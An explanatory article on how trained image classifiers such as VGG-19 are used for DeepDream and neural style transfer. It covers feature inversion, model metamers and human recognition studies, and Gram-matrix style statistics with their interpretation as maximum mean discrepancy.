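# Inceptionism and neural style transfer: how trained networks blend images, and what the results show about learned features

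## Trained image networks and the idea of optimising an image

Neural style transfer and Inceptionism are two ways to make pictures with a neural network trained to name the object in a photograph. Neural style transfer combines the objects and layout of one picture, the content image, with the colours, strokes and texture of another, the style image. Inceptionism, better known as DeepDream, works on a single picture and strengthens the patterns the network already responds to, so that birds appear in clouds and rocks turn into buildings. Both came out in the summer of 2015. Both keep the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed. A program changes the pixels of an image in many small steps to bring the responses inside the network closer to some goal.

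The Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which started DeepDream, presented its pictures as a way to look inside networks that work well for reasons their builders understand poorly. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

### From pixels to feature maps

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier takes that grid and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks, meaning most of their layers repeat one simple operation across the whole image. They were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The subset used in the ImageNet competitions from 2012 to 2014 had 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

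A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 pixels wide and 3 high. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant. If the total is negative, the program replaces it with zero, a step called rectification. The result is the filter's activation at that position. The program then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map, or channel. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left side and matching negative weights on its right gives high activations along vertical edges with a light area on the left and a dark one on the right, and activations near zero on plain surfaces.

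A layer has many filters, each of which produces a map. The next layer takes this stack of maps as input, just as the first layer took the colours. A 3×3 filter over 64 maps has 3×3×64 = 576 weights and can respond to a combination of patterns, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, moving an object across the photograph moves its activations across the maps. A feature map therefore records both the presence of a pattern and its position. Style transfer depends on keeping the position in one part of its calculation and discarding it in another.

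The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. With 3×3 filters, a first-layer activation has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. A second-layer activation depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer activations, whose receptive fields overlap, so its own receptive field is 5×5. In the third layer it is 7×7. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, therefore built their networks from stacked 3×3 layers instead of layers with larger filters. If each layer has C input and C output channels, three 3×3 layers need 27C² weights, while a single layer of 7×7 filters needs 49C². The stack also applies rectification three times instead of once.

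Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster. Max-pooling usually divides each feature map into blocks of 2×2 activations and keeps only the largest value in each block. This halves the grid's width and height, so one step on the new grid equals two on the old one, and every later filter reaches twice as far across the original image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general derivation and software for the calculations. The calculated sizes are upper limits, however. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence within a receptive field follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

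Pooling also discards information. It keeps only the largest value from each block of four activations and doesn't record where that value was. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced GoogLeNet, mentions the concern that max-pooling loses accurate spatial information, but adds that networks of this type had still done well at locating objects. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got crisp pictures by projecting activations back towards the pixels, but they reused the positions of the maxima from the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that this copies the geometric information instead of inferring it from the layer's output.

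### VGG-19 and GoogLeNet

VGG-19 is the largest of the networks that Simonyan and Zisserman tested at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. It has 16 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers that turn the last feature maps into class scores. Five max-pooling layers divide the convolutional part into five blocks, each working at its own scale. Layer names give the block and then the position within it, so conv4_2 is the second convolutional layer of the fourth block. The dimensions for an input of 224×224 pixels are as follows, with receptive fields calculated from the filter and pooling sizes.

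| First layer of block | Channels | Size of each feature map | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 64 | 224×224 | 3×3 |
| conv2_1 | 128 | 112×112 | 10×10 |
| conv3_1 | 256 | 56×56 | 24×24 |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 28×28 | 68×68 |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 14×14 | 156×156 |

At conv4_2, the layer from which the original style transfer method takes its content, the receptive field is 84×84 pixels, more than a third of the image's width. The photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. The first layer produces about 3.2 million activations, more than enough to hold a copy of the picture, while conv5_1, in the last block, produces 100,352, fewer than the numbers in the picture.

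Training one such network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models, so other groups could experiment on a strong classifier without training one. Style transfer uses only the convolutional and pooling layers. Because a filter can slide over a grid of any size, the input image can be any size.

GoogLeNet, Google's entry in the same 2014 competition, has 22 layers with weights and a more complicated design. Most of it consists of "Inception modules", which send their input through 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step in parallel, then stack the resulting maps into one output. Extra 1×1 filters reduce the number of channels before the larger filters, which limits both computation and the number of parameters. GoogLeNet used 12 times fewer parameters than the winning network of 2012. Szegedy and colleagues took the codename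 Inception from an earlier paper called "Network in network" and the internet meme "we need to go deeper". Mordvintsev and colleagues named their technique after the architecture.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training begins with a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. The back-propagation algorithm applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Together, these derivatives form the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats for each batch of photographs. Simonyan and Zisserman ran 370,000 such steps, with 256 images in each.

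The chain rule does not have to stop at the weights. It can run all the way to the input and find how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss. With θ for the weights, x for the pixels, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the two procedures are:

- training: θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, while the photographs stay fixed;
- optimising an image: x ← x − η ∂L/∂x, while the weights stay fixed.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) state the contrast in these terms in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The starting image may be random noise, a flat grey or a photograph. The program runs it through the network up to the chosen layers, computes a loss from their activations, carries the gradient back to the pixels, changes them slightly and repeats the process.

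Leaving rectification aside, the response of a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so the derivative of the response with respect to each pixel is the corresponding weight. Each step that raises the response adds a faint copy of these weights, the unit's filter, to the image. For a given overall contrast, the image that excites the unit most is the filter itself. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image because rectification blocks it wherever a unit is inactive, so the program has to recompute it at every step. The search can also end at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves even though a better one exists, and the result then depends on the starting image.

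Training VGG-19 means finding 144 million weights that work for photographs in general, while optimising a 224×224-pixel image only sets the 150,528 colour values of that image. The process starts over for each new image, and it uses no labels unless the loss contains a class score. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) note in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that their method relies mainly on the forward and backward pass of ordinary training, so existing software could run it on graphics processors. They first rescaled the network's weights so that each filter's mean activation, over images and positions, equals one, which can be done without changing the network's output. They also replaced max-pooling with average pooling, which made the textures slightly cleaner. Max-pooling passes the gradient only to the position with the largest value in each block, whereas average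 pooling divides it among all four.

Without further constraints, this procedure often gives poor pictures. A classifier learns from photographs, and Mahendran and Vedaldi describe its behaviour outside the domain of natural images as essentially "unspecified". Most possible grids of pixels lie outside that domain. Researchers therefore usually add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result close to the statistics of natural images. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that optimising noise towards the class "banana" did not work very well until they added such a constraint, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

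### From early visualisation to the summer of 2015

The idea of optimising an image long predates its fame, and Mahendran and Vedaldi trace it to work on early neural networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named one version "activation maximization". They held the weights fixed and adjusted the input by gradient ascent to increase a single unit's activation. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and natural image patches of 12×12, so the result may not hold for large classifiers.

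Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier in 2013. They maximised the score of one class minus a penalty on large pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the probability computed from it, because an image can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. Mahendran and Vedaldi turned to a different task, called inversion, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (December 2014). Starting from noise, they reconstructed a photograph using only a layer's activations and a generic image prior.

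The works that made the subject popular followed within four months. In May 2015 Gatys and colleagues published their texture model, which generates new samples of a texture from VGG-19's responses to one example. Google's Inceptionism post appeared on 18 June. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015), also from June, introduced tools for visualising features at every layer and new priors that made the results easier to recognise. Google published its DeepDream code in July. In August, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) combined inversion with the texture model from May to render a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky.

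### What an image can be optimised to do

All of these methods fit a scheme that Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote down. Let Φ(x) stand for the activations that image x produces in some layer. One then looks for the image that minimises

R(x) + C · ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀),

where R is the image prior, ℓ is the loss, Φ₀ is a target and C sets the balance between loss and prior. The choice of ℓ and Φ₀ decides what sort of picture comes out.

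One choice is to match the activations of a given photograph at each position. Φ₀ is then the response to that photograph, and ℓ is the squared distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖², divided by ‖Φ₀‖² to make layers comparable. Inversion and the content loss in style transfer both do this. A looser choice is to match only statistics of the activations, such as how strongly pairs of channels respond together, summed over all positions. The texture model does this, and style transfer adopts its method for the style image.

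The remaining choice is to increase the network's responses, with ℓ = −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩/Z, where the angle brackets denote a sum of the activations Φ(x) weighted by Φ₀, and Z is a scaling constant. If Φ₀ selects a single unit, the result is a feature visualisation. If Φ₀ consists of a photograph's own activations, the procedure amplifies the features that the photograph already activates. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this caricaturization and classify Inceptionism as an example of it.

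In matching, the source image itself brings the loss to zero. If a result matches closely but looks different from the source, the difference points to something the chosen activations or statistics do not determine. Amplification has no reference image for such a comparison, and how much it changes the image depends on the prior, the step size and the number of steps.

Mordvintsev and colleagues hoped that optimised images would help to check whether a network had learned the right features. In their best-known example, the images they optimised for the dumbbell class included a muscular arm, and they suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without one. The explanation is plausible, but work by Nguyen and colleagues, which Mahendran and Vedaldi discuss, gives reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues used genetic programming to produce images that a classifier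 assigned to any class they wanted but that looked like no member of any class. A strong response therefore doesn't guarantee a picture that means something to a person. When such a picture does appear, its order may have several sources. These include training, which fitted the weights to more than a million photographs; the architecture, which imposes small filters and identical weights at every position before training begins; and the prior, starting image and source pictures that the experimenter supplied.

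## Content: what a layer preserves of an image

In style transfer, the content of a photograph means the activations it produces in one chosen layer, including their positions. In ordinary speech, the content of a picture is what it shows, such as a river with houses along the bank. The two meanings coincide only if the layer's activations determine the objects in the image but allow everything else to vary, which experiments can test.

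Let P_ij be the activation of filter i at position j for the photograph, and F_ij the same activation for the image that the program is generating. In the VGG-19 layer conv4_2 there are 512 filters and 28×28 positions, so each image has 401,408 such values. The content loss that Gatys and colleagues use is

L = ½ Σ_ij (F_ij − P_ij)².

The sum compares every filter at every position separately. If a boat moves from the left of the picture to the right, the filters that respond to boats may give the same total response, but the loss rises because the high activations are in the wrong places. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative. The derivative with respect to one activation F_ij is F_ij − P_ij where F_ij is positive, and zero where rectification blocks the gradient.

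### Inversion from white noise

Inversion minimises only the content loss. The program runs the photograph through the network and stores its activations P in the chosen layer. It then fills a new image with white noise, which is an independent random value for each colour of each pixel. It adjusts these pixels by gradient descent until the loss between F and P stops falling.

Once the program has stored P, it no longer uses the photograph, so anything specific to the photograph that appears in the result must have come through the stored activations. The search starts from noise because, if it started from the photograph, the loss would be zero from the outset and the result would not show what the activations preserve.

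Gatys and colleagues took the method from Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. The original version adds two image priors to the loss. One takes each pixel's deviation from the mean and sums the sixth powers, which keeps the values from running out of range. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R = Σ_ij [(x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²]^(β/2).

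With β = 1, the reconstructions had isolated bright spikes, because this penalty depends on the size of a change in brightness and hardly on its sharpness. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge point out in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the later conference version of their work, that they use no such prior.

### What survives at each depth

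Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations in each layer of a close copy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. None of the photographs were in the network's training set. Reconstructions from the first few layers recovered almost the whole image. Those from all the convolutional layers were photographically faithful, though they grew fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers, with 4,096 activations each, produced compositions of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers showed several birds, or parts of birds, at different positions and sizes. Some of the original's visual elements survived even in the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers, one for each class.

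Gatys and colleagues reconstructed a photograph from the first layer of each of VGG-19's five blocks. The results from conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1 were almost perfect. Those from conv4_1 and conv5_1 kept the objects and their arrangement but lost detailed pixel information, so Gatys and colleagues named the responses of the higher layers the "content representation". Some loss is expected at conv5_1, which has fewer activations than the photograph has colour values. But conv4_1 has more than twice as many activations as there are colour values, so a shortage of activations can't explain the loss there. Rectification and three rounds of pooling come before that layer, and both can turn different inputs into the same output.

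A different approach suggests that low-level information survives through more layers than these pictures imply. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn activations back into images. It recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers and even from the predicted class probabilities. Some of this detail may come from the second network's training rather than from the activations, since a network trained on photographs can colour a lemon yellow without any record of the colour in this particular picture.

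### From reconstructions to invariance

A function is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. For example, max-pooling produces the output 3 for both (3, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 3, 1), so it is invariant to that rearrangement. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, every later layer also produces the same output for both blocks, so invariance can grow with depth but never shrink.

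Researchers can use reconstructions to find such invariances without guessing them in advance. If different images produce the same activations in a layer, the layer is invariant to whatever distinguishes them. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the inversion repeatedly from different noise and interpreted the differences between the results as invariances. The several flamingos suggest that the deep layers tolerate large changes in position and scale.

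A match that looks the same as the photograph shows much less about what the layer preserves than one that looks different, because another search might have found a stranger image whose activations matched equally well. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, a study of human vision, notes that the images in any such experiment are a small subset of all possible matches, and that the procedure that generates them can strongly influence the outcome. Matches are also never exact, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough.

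Gatys and colleagues conjectured that deep layers hold content because, to recognise objects, a network has to become invariant to all variation that preserves an object's identity. If training produced only invariances of this kind, any image that matched a photograph of a dog in a deep layer would still look like a dog.

### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image in one layer of a network. They generated model metamers by inversion from white noise, without an image prior, then measured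 whether people recognised them.

The experimenters chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and chair, and ran 24,000 optimisation steps for each metamer. Rectification blocks the gradient where the photograph activates a filter and the noise does not, so they let the gradient pass through the rectification at the matched layer. They used a metamer in the experiment only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to be closer to those of its photograph, on three separate measures, than the activations of any of a million random pairs of training images were to each other. The network also had to assign the metamer to the same category as the photograph.

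Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and then picked one of 16 icons. Guessing gives about 6% correct, while participants in a laboratory pilot had reached 89% on natural photographs. For ten networks, five of them pretrained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet set, recognition of the metamers fell with depth and came close to chance at the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise, and the participants' errors had no detectable pattern. The networks still classified the metamers as they did the photographs. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, so training on labels does not explain why people failed to recognize the metamers.

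High scores in the early layers are weak evidence of human-like vision. A metamer from an early layer is nearly a copy of its photograph, and Feather and colleagues note that a model that returned its input unchanged would also pass the test. The deep layers are the informative ones, because their metamers can differ from the photograph.

Adversarial training made networks' deep metamers much more recognisable to people, though still less recognisable than photographs. In this kind of training, a program computes a small change to each image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network then trains on the changed image with the correct label. Training with random changes of the same size did not produce this improvement. Resistance to adversarial changes apparently does not explain the improvement by itself, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance had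 no significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were (ρ = 0.31, P = 0.099).

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to classify late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used classifier, while metamers from adversarially trained networks transferred better. Across 219 network stages, other networks tended to recognise the metamers that people recognised. Much of the mismatch with people thus comes from invariances that are specific to one network and that its task did not require.

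People might each have invariances that others don't share, which would make the comparison unfair. Nobody can check this directly, since making metamers for a brain would require access to its responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a system can recognise objects without them. That seems a good answer for networks, but it doesn't settle how much two people differ.

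These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the VGG-19 reconstructions, which also used no prior but kept objects recognisable at conv5_1. Depth explains part of the difference, since recognition was worst at the very last stages. The average pooling that Gatys and colleagues used may also contribute, because it smooths each feature map while reducing its resolution. Feather and colleagues found that a version of AlexNet with smoothing before each reduction in resolution produced much more recognisable metamers from its intermediate stages, but hardly better ones from the last. Average pooling may therefore have made VGG-19's deeper layers appear to preserve more of the image than they do in the network as trained.

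### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Two groups have since repeated the test with networks classifying the images. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, made metamers of 120 photographs for a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. They then had six other kinds of network, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, sort the metamers into 12 categories. Random guessing would be correct about 8% of the time.

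| Source of the metamers | Layer matched | Correct, standard judges | Correct, adversarially trained judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Middle | 94% | 88% |
| Standard ResNet50 | Late | 31% | 12% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Middle | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Late | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The pattern agrees with the earlier study, but the low figures should be read with some caution. In the late layer of the standard network, the metamers lay on average 357 units from their targets, almost as far apart as two photographs of the same category (385 units). For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The standard network's late metamers were therefore poor matches by this measure, and they may be hard to recognise partly because the optimisation did not get very far. This doubt applies less to the human experiment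 of Feather and colleagues, because their activation matches were generally good and the remaining variation did not predict recognition.

The 99% figures are also limited to metamers, which stay close to their photograph. Tausani and colleagues used a second procedure that moves an image as far as possible from a reference, as measured in a chosen layer, while keeping one class unit's response roughly steady. Keeping one unit steady is a looser constraint than matching a whole layer. The 25 human participants recognised images from the adversarially trained network more easily than those from the standard one, but this advantage shrank as the search moved to deeper layers. An adversarially trained network can apparently behave well close to the photograph but less well further away.

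In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that VGG-19's metamers became unrecognisable in the intermediate or deeper layers. So did those of a vision transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image directly instead of sliding small filters over it. The VGG-19 result bears on style transfer because its content layer, conv4_2, is the tenth of that network's 16 convolutional layers. The group then matched one image to four different convolutional networks in turn, ten steps at a time. The late-stage metamers became recognisable, as would be expected if each network has its own invariances and matching all four keeps the image from relying on those of any one. Average accuracy at the late stage was about 42%, against less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. The group evaluated the metamers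 with other networks and numerical measures of image quality, so the claim that these metamers are more human-like has not yet been tested with people.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, used a program that altered a photograph along directions taken from a network's features and adjusted the alteration according to whether participants could tell the result from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on low-level features than to changes based on high-level ones. The group takes this as a sign that people and the network agree less in the early layers, the reverse of what the metamer experiments suggest. Both findings may be right, because Kamao and colleagues varied statistics summed over all positions, which describe texture rather than content as defined here, and asked participants to tell images apart, not to name an object.

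### How an image prior can hide the problem

Suppose a layer gives the same response to a photograph of a dog, a smoother picture of the dog and a field of noise. Without a prior, a search for an image that produces this response may return any of the three. With a prior that penalises rough images, it returns the smoother picture. The viewer then concludes that the layer's response specified a dog, although the noise matches that response equally well.

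Mahendran and Vedaldi's own results show this effect. When they greatly weakened the prior, the inversions still matched the activations very accurately but had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". For the last layer, the average error was 5.3% with the weakest total-variation penalty and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger. They chose the stronger penalty for the deep layers because it gave pictures people could interpret. That is reasonable for a visualisation, but those pictures matched the activations less closely.

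To measure how much the prior contributes, Feather and colleagues added the same two priors when they made metamers for AlexNet. People recognised more of the images, though fewer than with adversarial training and far fewer than with photographs. The activation matches tended to get worse. They think such priors defeat the purpose of the test, because the priors hide how much a network's invariances differ from human ones.

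Generators trained on photographs are much stronger priors than a smoothness penalty. *FeatInv* (2025) inverts feature maps with a diffusion model, a program trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Its pictures look natural, but the paper reports only that the cosine similarity between their activations and the target's is above 0.57 for two modern networks, where 1 would mean the activations are proportional. The networks' top-five predictions agreed in at least 94% of cases, so the images keep much of what matters for classification. Fur or foliage in such a picture may still come from the generator's training rather than the layer.

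A prior can also make a layer seem to preserve less of an image than it does. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed images with a "deep image prior", which restricts the search to pictures that a convolutional generator produces easily. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the search was unstable and often ended in a single uniform colour. Such a result reflects a failed search and is not evidence that the layer kept nothing of the image.

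## Style: feature correlations without positions

The content loss compares two images position by position, so it rises when a boat moves across the picture. Brushwork is not tied to particular positions. Two patches of sky from the same Van Gogh painting differ at almost every pixel, but a viewer can tell that they belong together. To compare them, a program needs a description of which features occur, and which occur together, but not where. Gatys and colleagues took this description from their earlier model for generating textures, which are images, such as gravel or bark, that look statistically the same all over.

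As before, F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k in one layer. The Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

To calculate an entry, the program multiplies the activations of channels i and j at each position and adds the products. An entry on the diagonal, G_ii, is the sum of the squared activations of channel i and measures how strongly that channel responds overall. An entry off the diagonal is large only if both channels are active at the same positions. People often call these entries correlations, but the formula omits an important step in calculating a statistical correlation, which is subtracting the channels' means.

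Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. The first channel responds to blue paint and the second to curved strokes. In one image the first channel's activations are (1,0,1,0) and the second's are (0,1,0,1), so the blue patches have no curved strokes and the curved strokes are not blue. In another image both channels are (1,0,1,0), so every blue patch has a curved stroke. The Gram matrices are

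- alternating image: [[2,0],[0,2]];
- coinciding image: [[2,2],[2,2]].

Each channel is equally active in both images, so the diagonals agree. Only the off-diagonal entries show that the second image has blue curves.

The style loss for one layer is the squared difference between two such matrices, G for the image that the program is generating and A for the style image:

E = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)²,

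where N is the number of channels and M the number of positions. In the example, the two off-diagonal entries each differ by 2, so the sum is 4 + 4 = 8. The divisor is 4 · 2² · 4² = 256, and the loss is 8/256, or about 0.03. Without the divisor, a layer could dominate merely because its matrix has more entries or its feature maps have more positions. The total style loss is a weighted sum over layers, Σ_l w_l E_l.

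Shuffling the positions of both channels together doesn't change the Gram matrix. If positions 1 and 2 trade places, the alternating image becomes (0,1,1,0) with (1,0,0,1), and its matrix is still [[2,0],[0,2]] because the sum contains the same products in a different order. Moving only one channel does change the matrix. For example, shifting (0,1,0,1) by one step gives (1,0,1,0), which turns the alternating image into the coinciding one. Rearranging the image's pixels would also change the matrix, since each activation depends on a whole patch of the image. This is why the result keeps the strokes but not their positions.

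The derivative of the loss shows how the program corrects an image. Where F_ik is positive, it is

∂E/∂F_ik = 1/(N²M²) · Σ_j (G_ij − A_ij) F_jk.

If the program starts from the coinciding image and the target is the alternating one, G₁₂ − A₁₂ is 2. The term for the second channel then lowers the first channel wherever the second is active, so the program makes the curved strokes less blue wherever they appear in the picture.

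Gatys and colleagues found one case where the generated textures kept a little information about position. A source image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the textures generated from it had the box near the same corner. They found that some feature maps in VGG-19, from conv3_1 onwards, have high activations only along their edges. Those channels mark the border, so features that occur together with them stay near it. They suggested that this might come from the network's padding, the border of zeros that lets filters work at the edge of an image, but left the question open.

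### From pixel statistics to network features

The idea that a set of statistics can define a texture goes back to the vision researcher Béla Julesz, who conjectured in 1962 that the joint histograms of a texture's pixels, up to some order, describe it uniquely. A first-order histogram counts how often each brightness occurs. A second-order histogram counts pairs, such as how often a dark pixel lies three pixels to the left of a light one. If the conjecture is right, two images with the same histograms should look like the same texture even if they have no patch in common.

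Later models took their statistics from the responses of filters that resemble the early stages of mammalian vision. Gatys and colleagues thought the model that Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published in 2000 was probably the best of these. It passes the source image through a fixed bank of linear filters at several scales and orientations and calculates a hand-picked set of statistics, including correlations between pairs of filter responses. It then adjusts a random image until its statistics match those of the source.

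Some evidence suggests that these statistics capture what people mean by a texture. In *Textures vs Non-Textures*, eight observers judged whether natural images were textures and whether copies synthesised from the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics resembled the originals. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.92, so the images people classed as textures were largely those the statistics could reproduce. Okada and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*, recast the same statistics in terms of frequencies. They kept the spectra of a natural texture's brightness and local energy but randomised the phases, which determine where each wave begins. The result still looked like the original.

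Gatys and colleagues kept Portilla and Simoncelli's scheme but replaced the linear filter bank with a trained VGG-19 and the hand-picked statistics with a single kind, the Gram matrix. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* lists two drawbacks of more realistic texture models: generating an image takes longer, and the space of possible textures becomes harder to describe and navigate.

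### Texture quality and the number of statistics

Gatys and colleagues tested what each layer contributes by generating textures from white noise while matching Gram matrices in more and more layers. With conv1_1 alone, the results had little structure and resembled noise with the same frequencies as the source. Each further layer added larger-scale structure. With all layers up to pool4, the fourth pooling layer, the generated versions of natural textures were almost indistinguishable from their sources, and adding layers beyond pool4 did not improve them.

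When applied to an ordinary photograph, the procedure kept small regions intact but scattered them over the image. The regions scattered because the loss does not constrain where patches sit relative to one another. The intact regions grew as the program matched deeper layers, because deeper activations have larger receptive fields. Each depends on a larger patch of the image, and the contents of that patch must fit together.

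A layer with N channels contributes N(N+1)/2 numbers, because G_ij equals G_ji. For the 512 channels of conv4_1 that is 131,328 numbers, whatever the size of the image. Gatys and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the total:

| Statistics matched | Numbers in the description | Quality of the textures |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices of all layers up to pool4 | about 852,000 | Almost indistinguishable from the source |
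| Gram matrices of conv1_1 and the first four pooling layers | about 177,000 | Hardly any loss |
| The same five layers, reduced to 64 principal components each | about 10,000 | Little further effect |
| Only the mean of each channel in these five layers | 1,024 | Already "interesting textures" |

Principal components are the combinations of channels along which the activations vary most. The full description has more than five times as many numbers as a 224×224-pixel image has colour values. If all the numbers were independent constraints, hardly any image except the source could satisfy them. The reductions suggest that most of the numbers are redundant, at least for the visible quality of a texture.

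Gatys and colleagues assessed quality by looking at the images and did not run an experiment with participants. *Beyond Bouma's window*, a study of why people find it hard to recognise objects among close neighbours, supports their assessment, describing the synthesised textures as often indistinguishable from the original. But when the study's stimuli contained a vernier, a pair of lines with a small sideways offset between them, the offset was poorly visible in the synthesised images. The model was never meant for such pictures, but the example shows how easily it loses an exact spatial relation.

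Brick walls and other very regular, man-made surfaces also came out badly. The individual bricks looked right, but the rows did not line up. A close relative of AlexNet produced worse textures than the trained VGG-19, with a visible grid on top, which Gatys and colleagues attributed to its larger filters and strides. VGG-19 with random weights failed altogether in their test.

### Recognising objects from Gram matrices

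Gram matrices discard the layout of a photograph but keep much of the information needed to identify the object in it. Gatys and colleagues calculated the Gram matrices of all the images in the ImageNet training set. For each layer they trained a linear classifier, which gives every class a score equal to a weighted sum of the matrix entries. Accuracy rose with depth. At pool5, the last pooling layer, the correct class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes for 87.7% of the validation images, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19.

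For ImageNet's classes, a system can recognise objects almost as well as VGG-19 without information about each feature's position in the last feature maps. Gatys and colleagues think this should be expected. In a convolutional network, the activations move when the object moves, but the label stays the same, so what the object is and where it is can be read out separately. A system might label an image "dog" because it contains features for fur, a snout and an ear, regardless of their arrangement.

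The result doesn't show that the network ignores shape. A receptive field at pool5 is wider than the 224-pixel image, so a single activation can depend on the arrangement of parts, such as two eyes above a snout. The Gram matrix discards the position of that activation but not the arrangement it responds to. Effective receptive fields are smaller, though, and it is uncertain how much of the arrangement they cover. The linear classifier was also new, so it shows that position-free information is sufficient for classification, but VGG-19's own fully connected layers have access to positions and may use them. Cue-conflict images were made to answer a separate question, whether classifiers rely on texture when it conflicts with shape.

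### Style as a distribution of features

In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) explained why a table of products captures style. They rewrote the loss as a distance between two distributions.

The N activations at position k, one per channel, form a vector f_k. The image is then a set of M points in N-dimensional space, and shuffling the positions does not change the set. The style image has its own set of points, s_l.

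Statisticians use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, to judge whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. A function φ turns each sample into a list of measurements. One averages the measurements over each set, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two averages. The calculation needs only the inner products K(x,y) = φ(x)ᵀφ(y), which are known as the kernel:

MMD² = (1/M²) Σ_k Σ_l [K(f_k, f_l) + K(s_k, s_l) − 2K(f_k, s_l)].

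The style loss has the same form. Expanding the square gives

Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)² = Σ_ij G_ij² + Σ_ij A_ij² − 2 Σ_ij G_ij A_ij.

Write S_il for the style image's activations and insert the definitions of G and A into the last sum:

Σ_ij G_ij A_ij = Σ_ij Σ_k Σ_l F_ik F_jk S_il S_jl.

Now sum over the channels first. The terms with i and the terms with j separate into two identical factors:

Σ_k Σ_l (Σ_i F_ik S_il)(Σ_j F_jk S_jl) = Σ_k Σ_l (f_kᵀs_l)².

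The same steps turn the sum of G_ij² into Σ_k Σ_l (f_kᵀf_l)² and the sum of A_ij² into Σ_k Σ_l (s_kᵀs_l)². With K(x,y) = (xᵀy)², the style loss is therefore

E = MMD² / (4N²).

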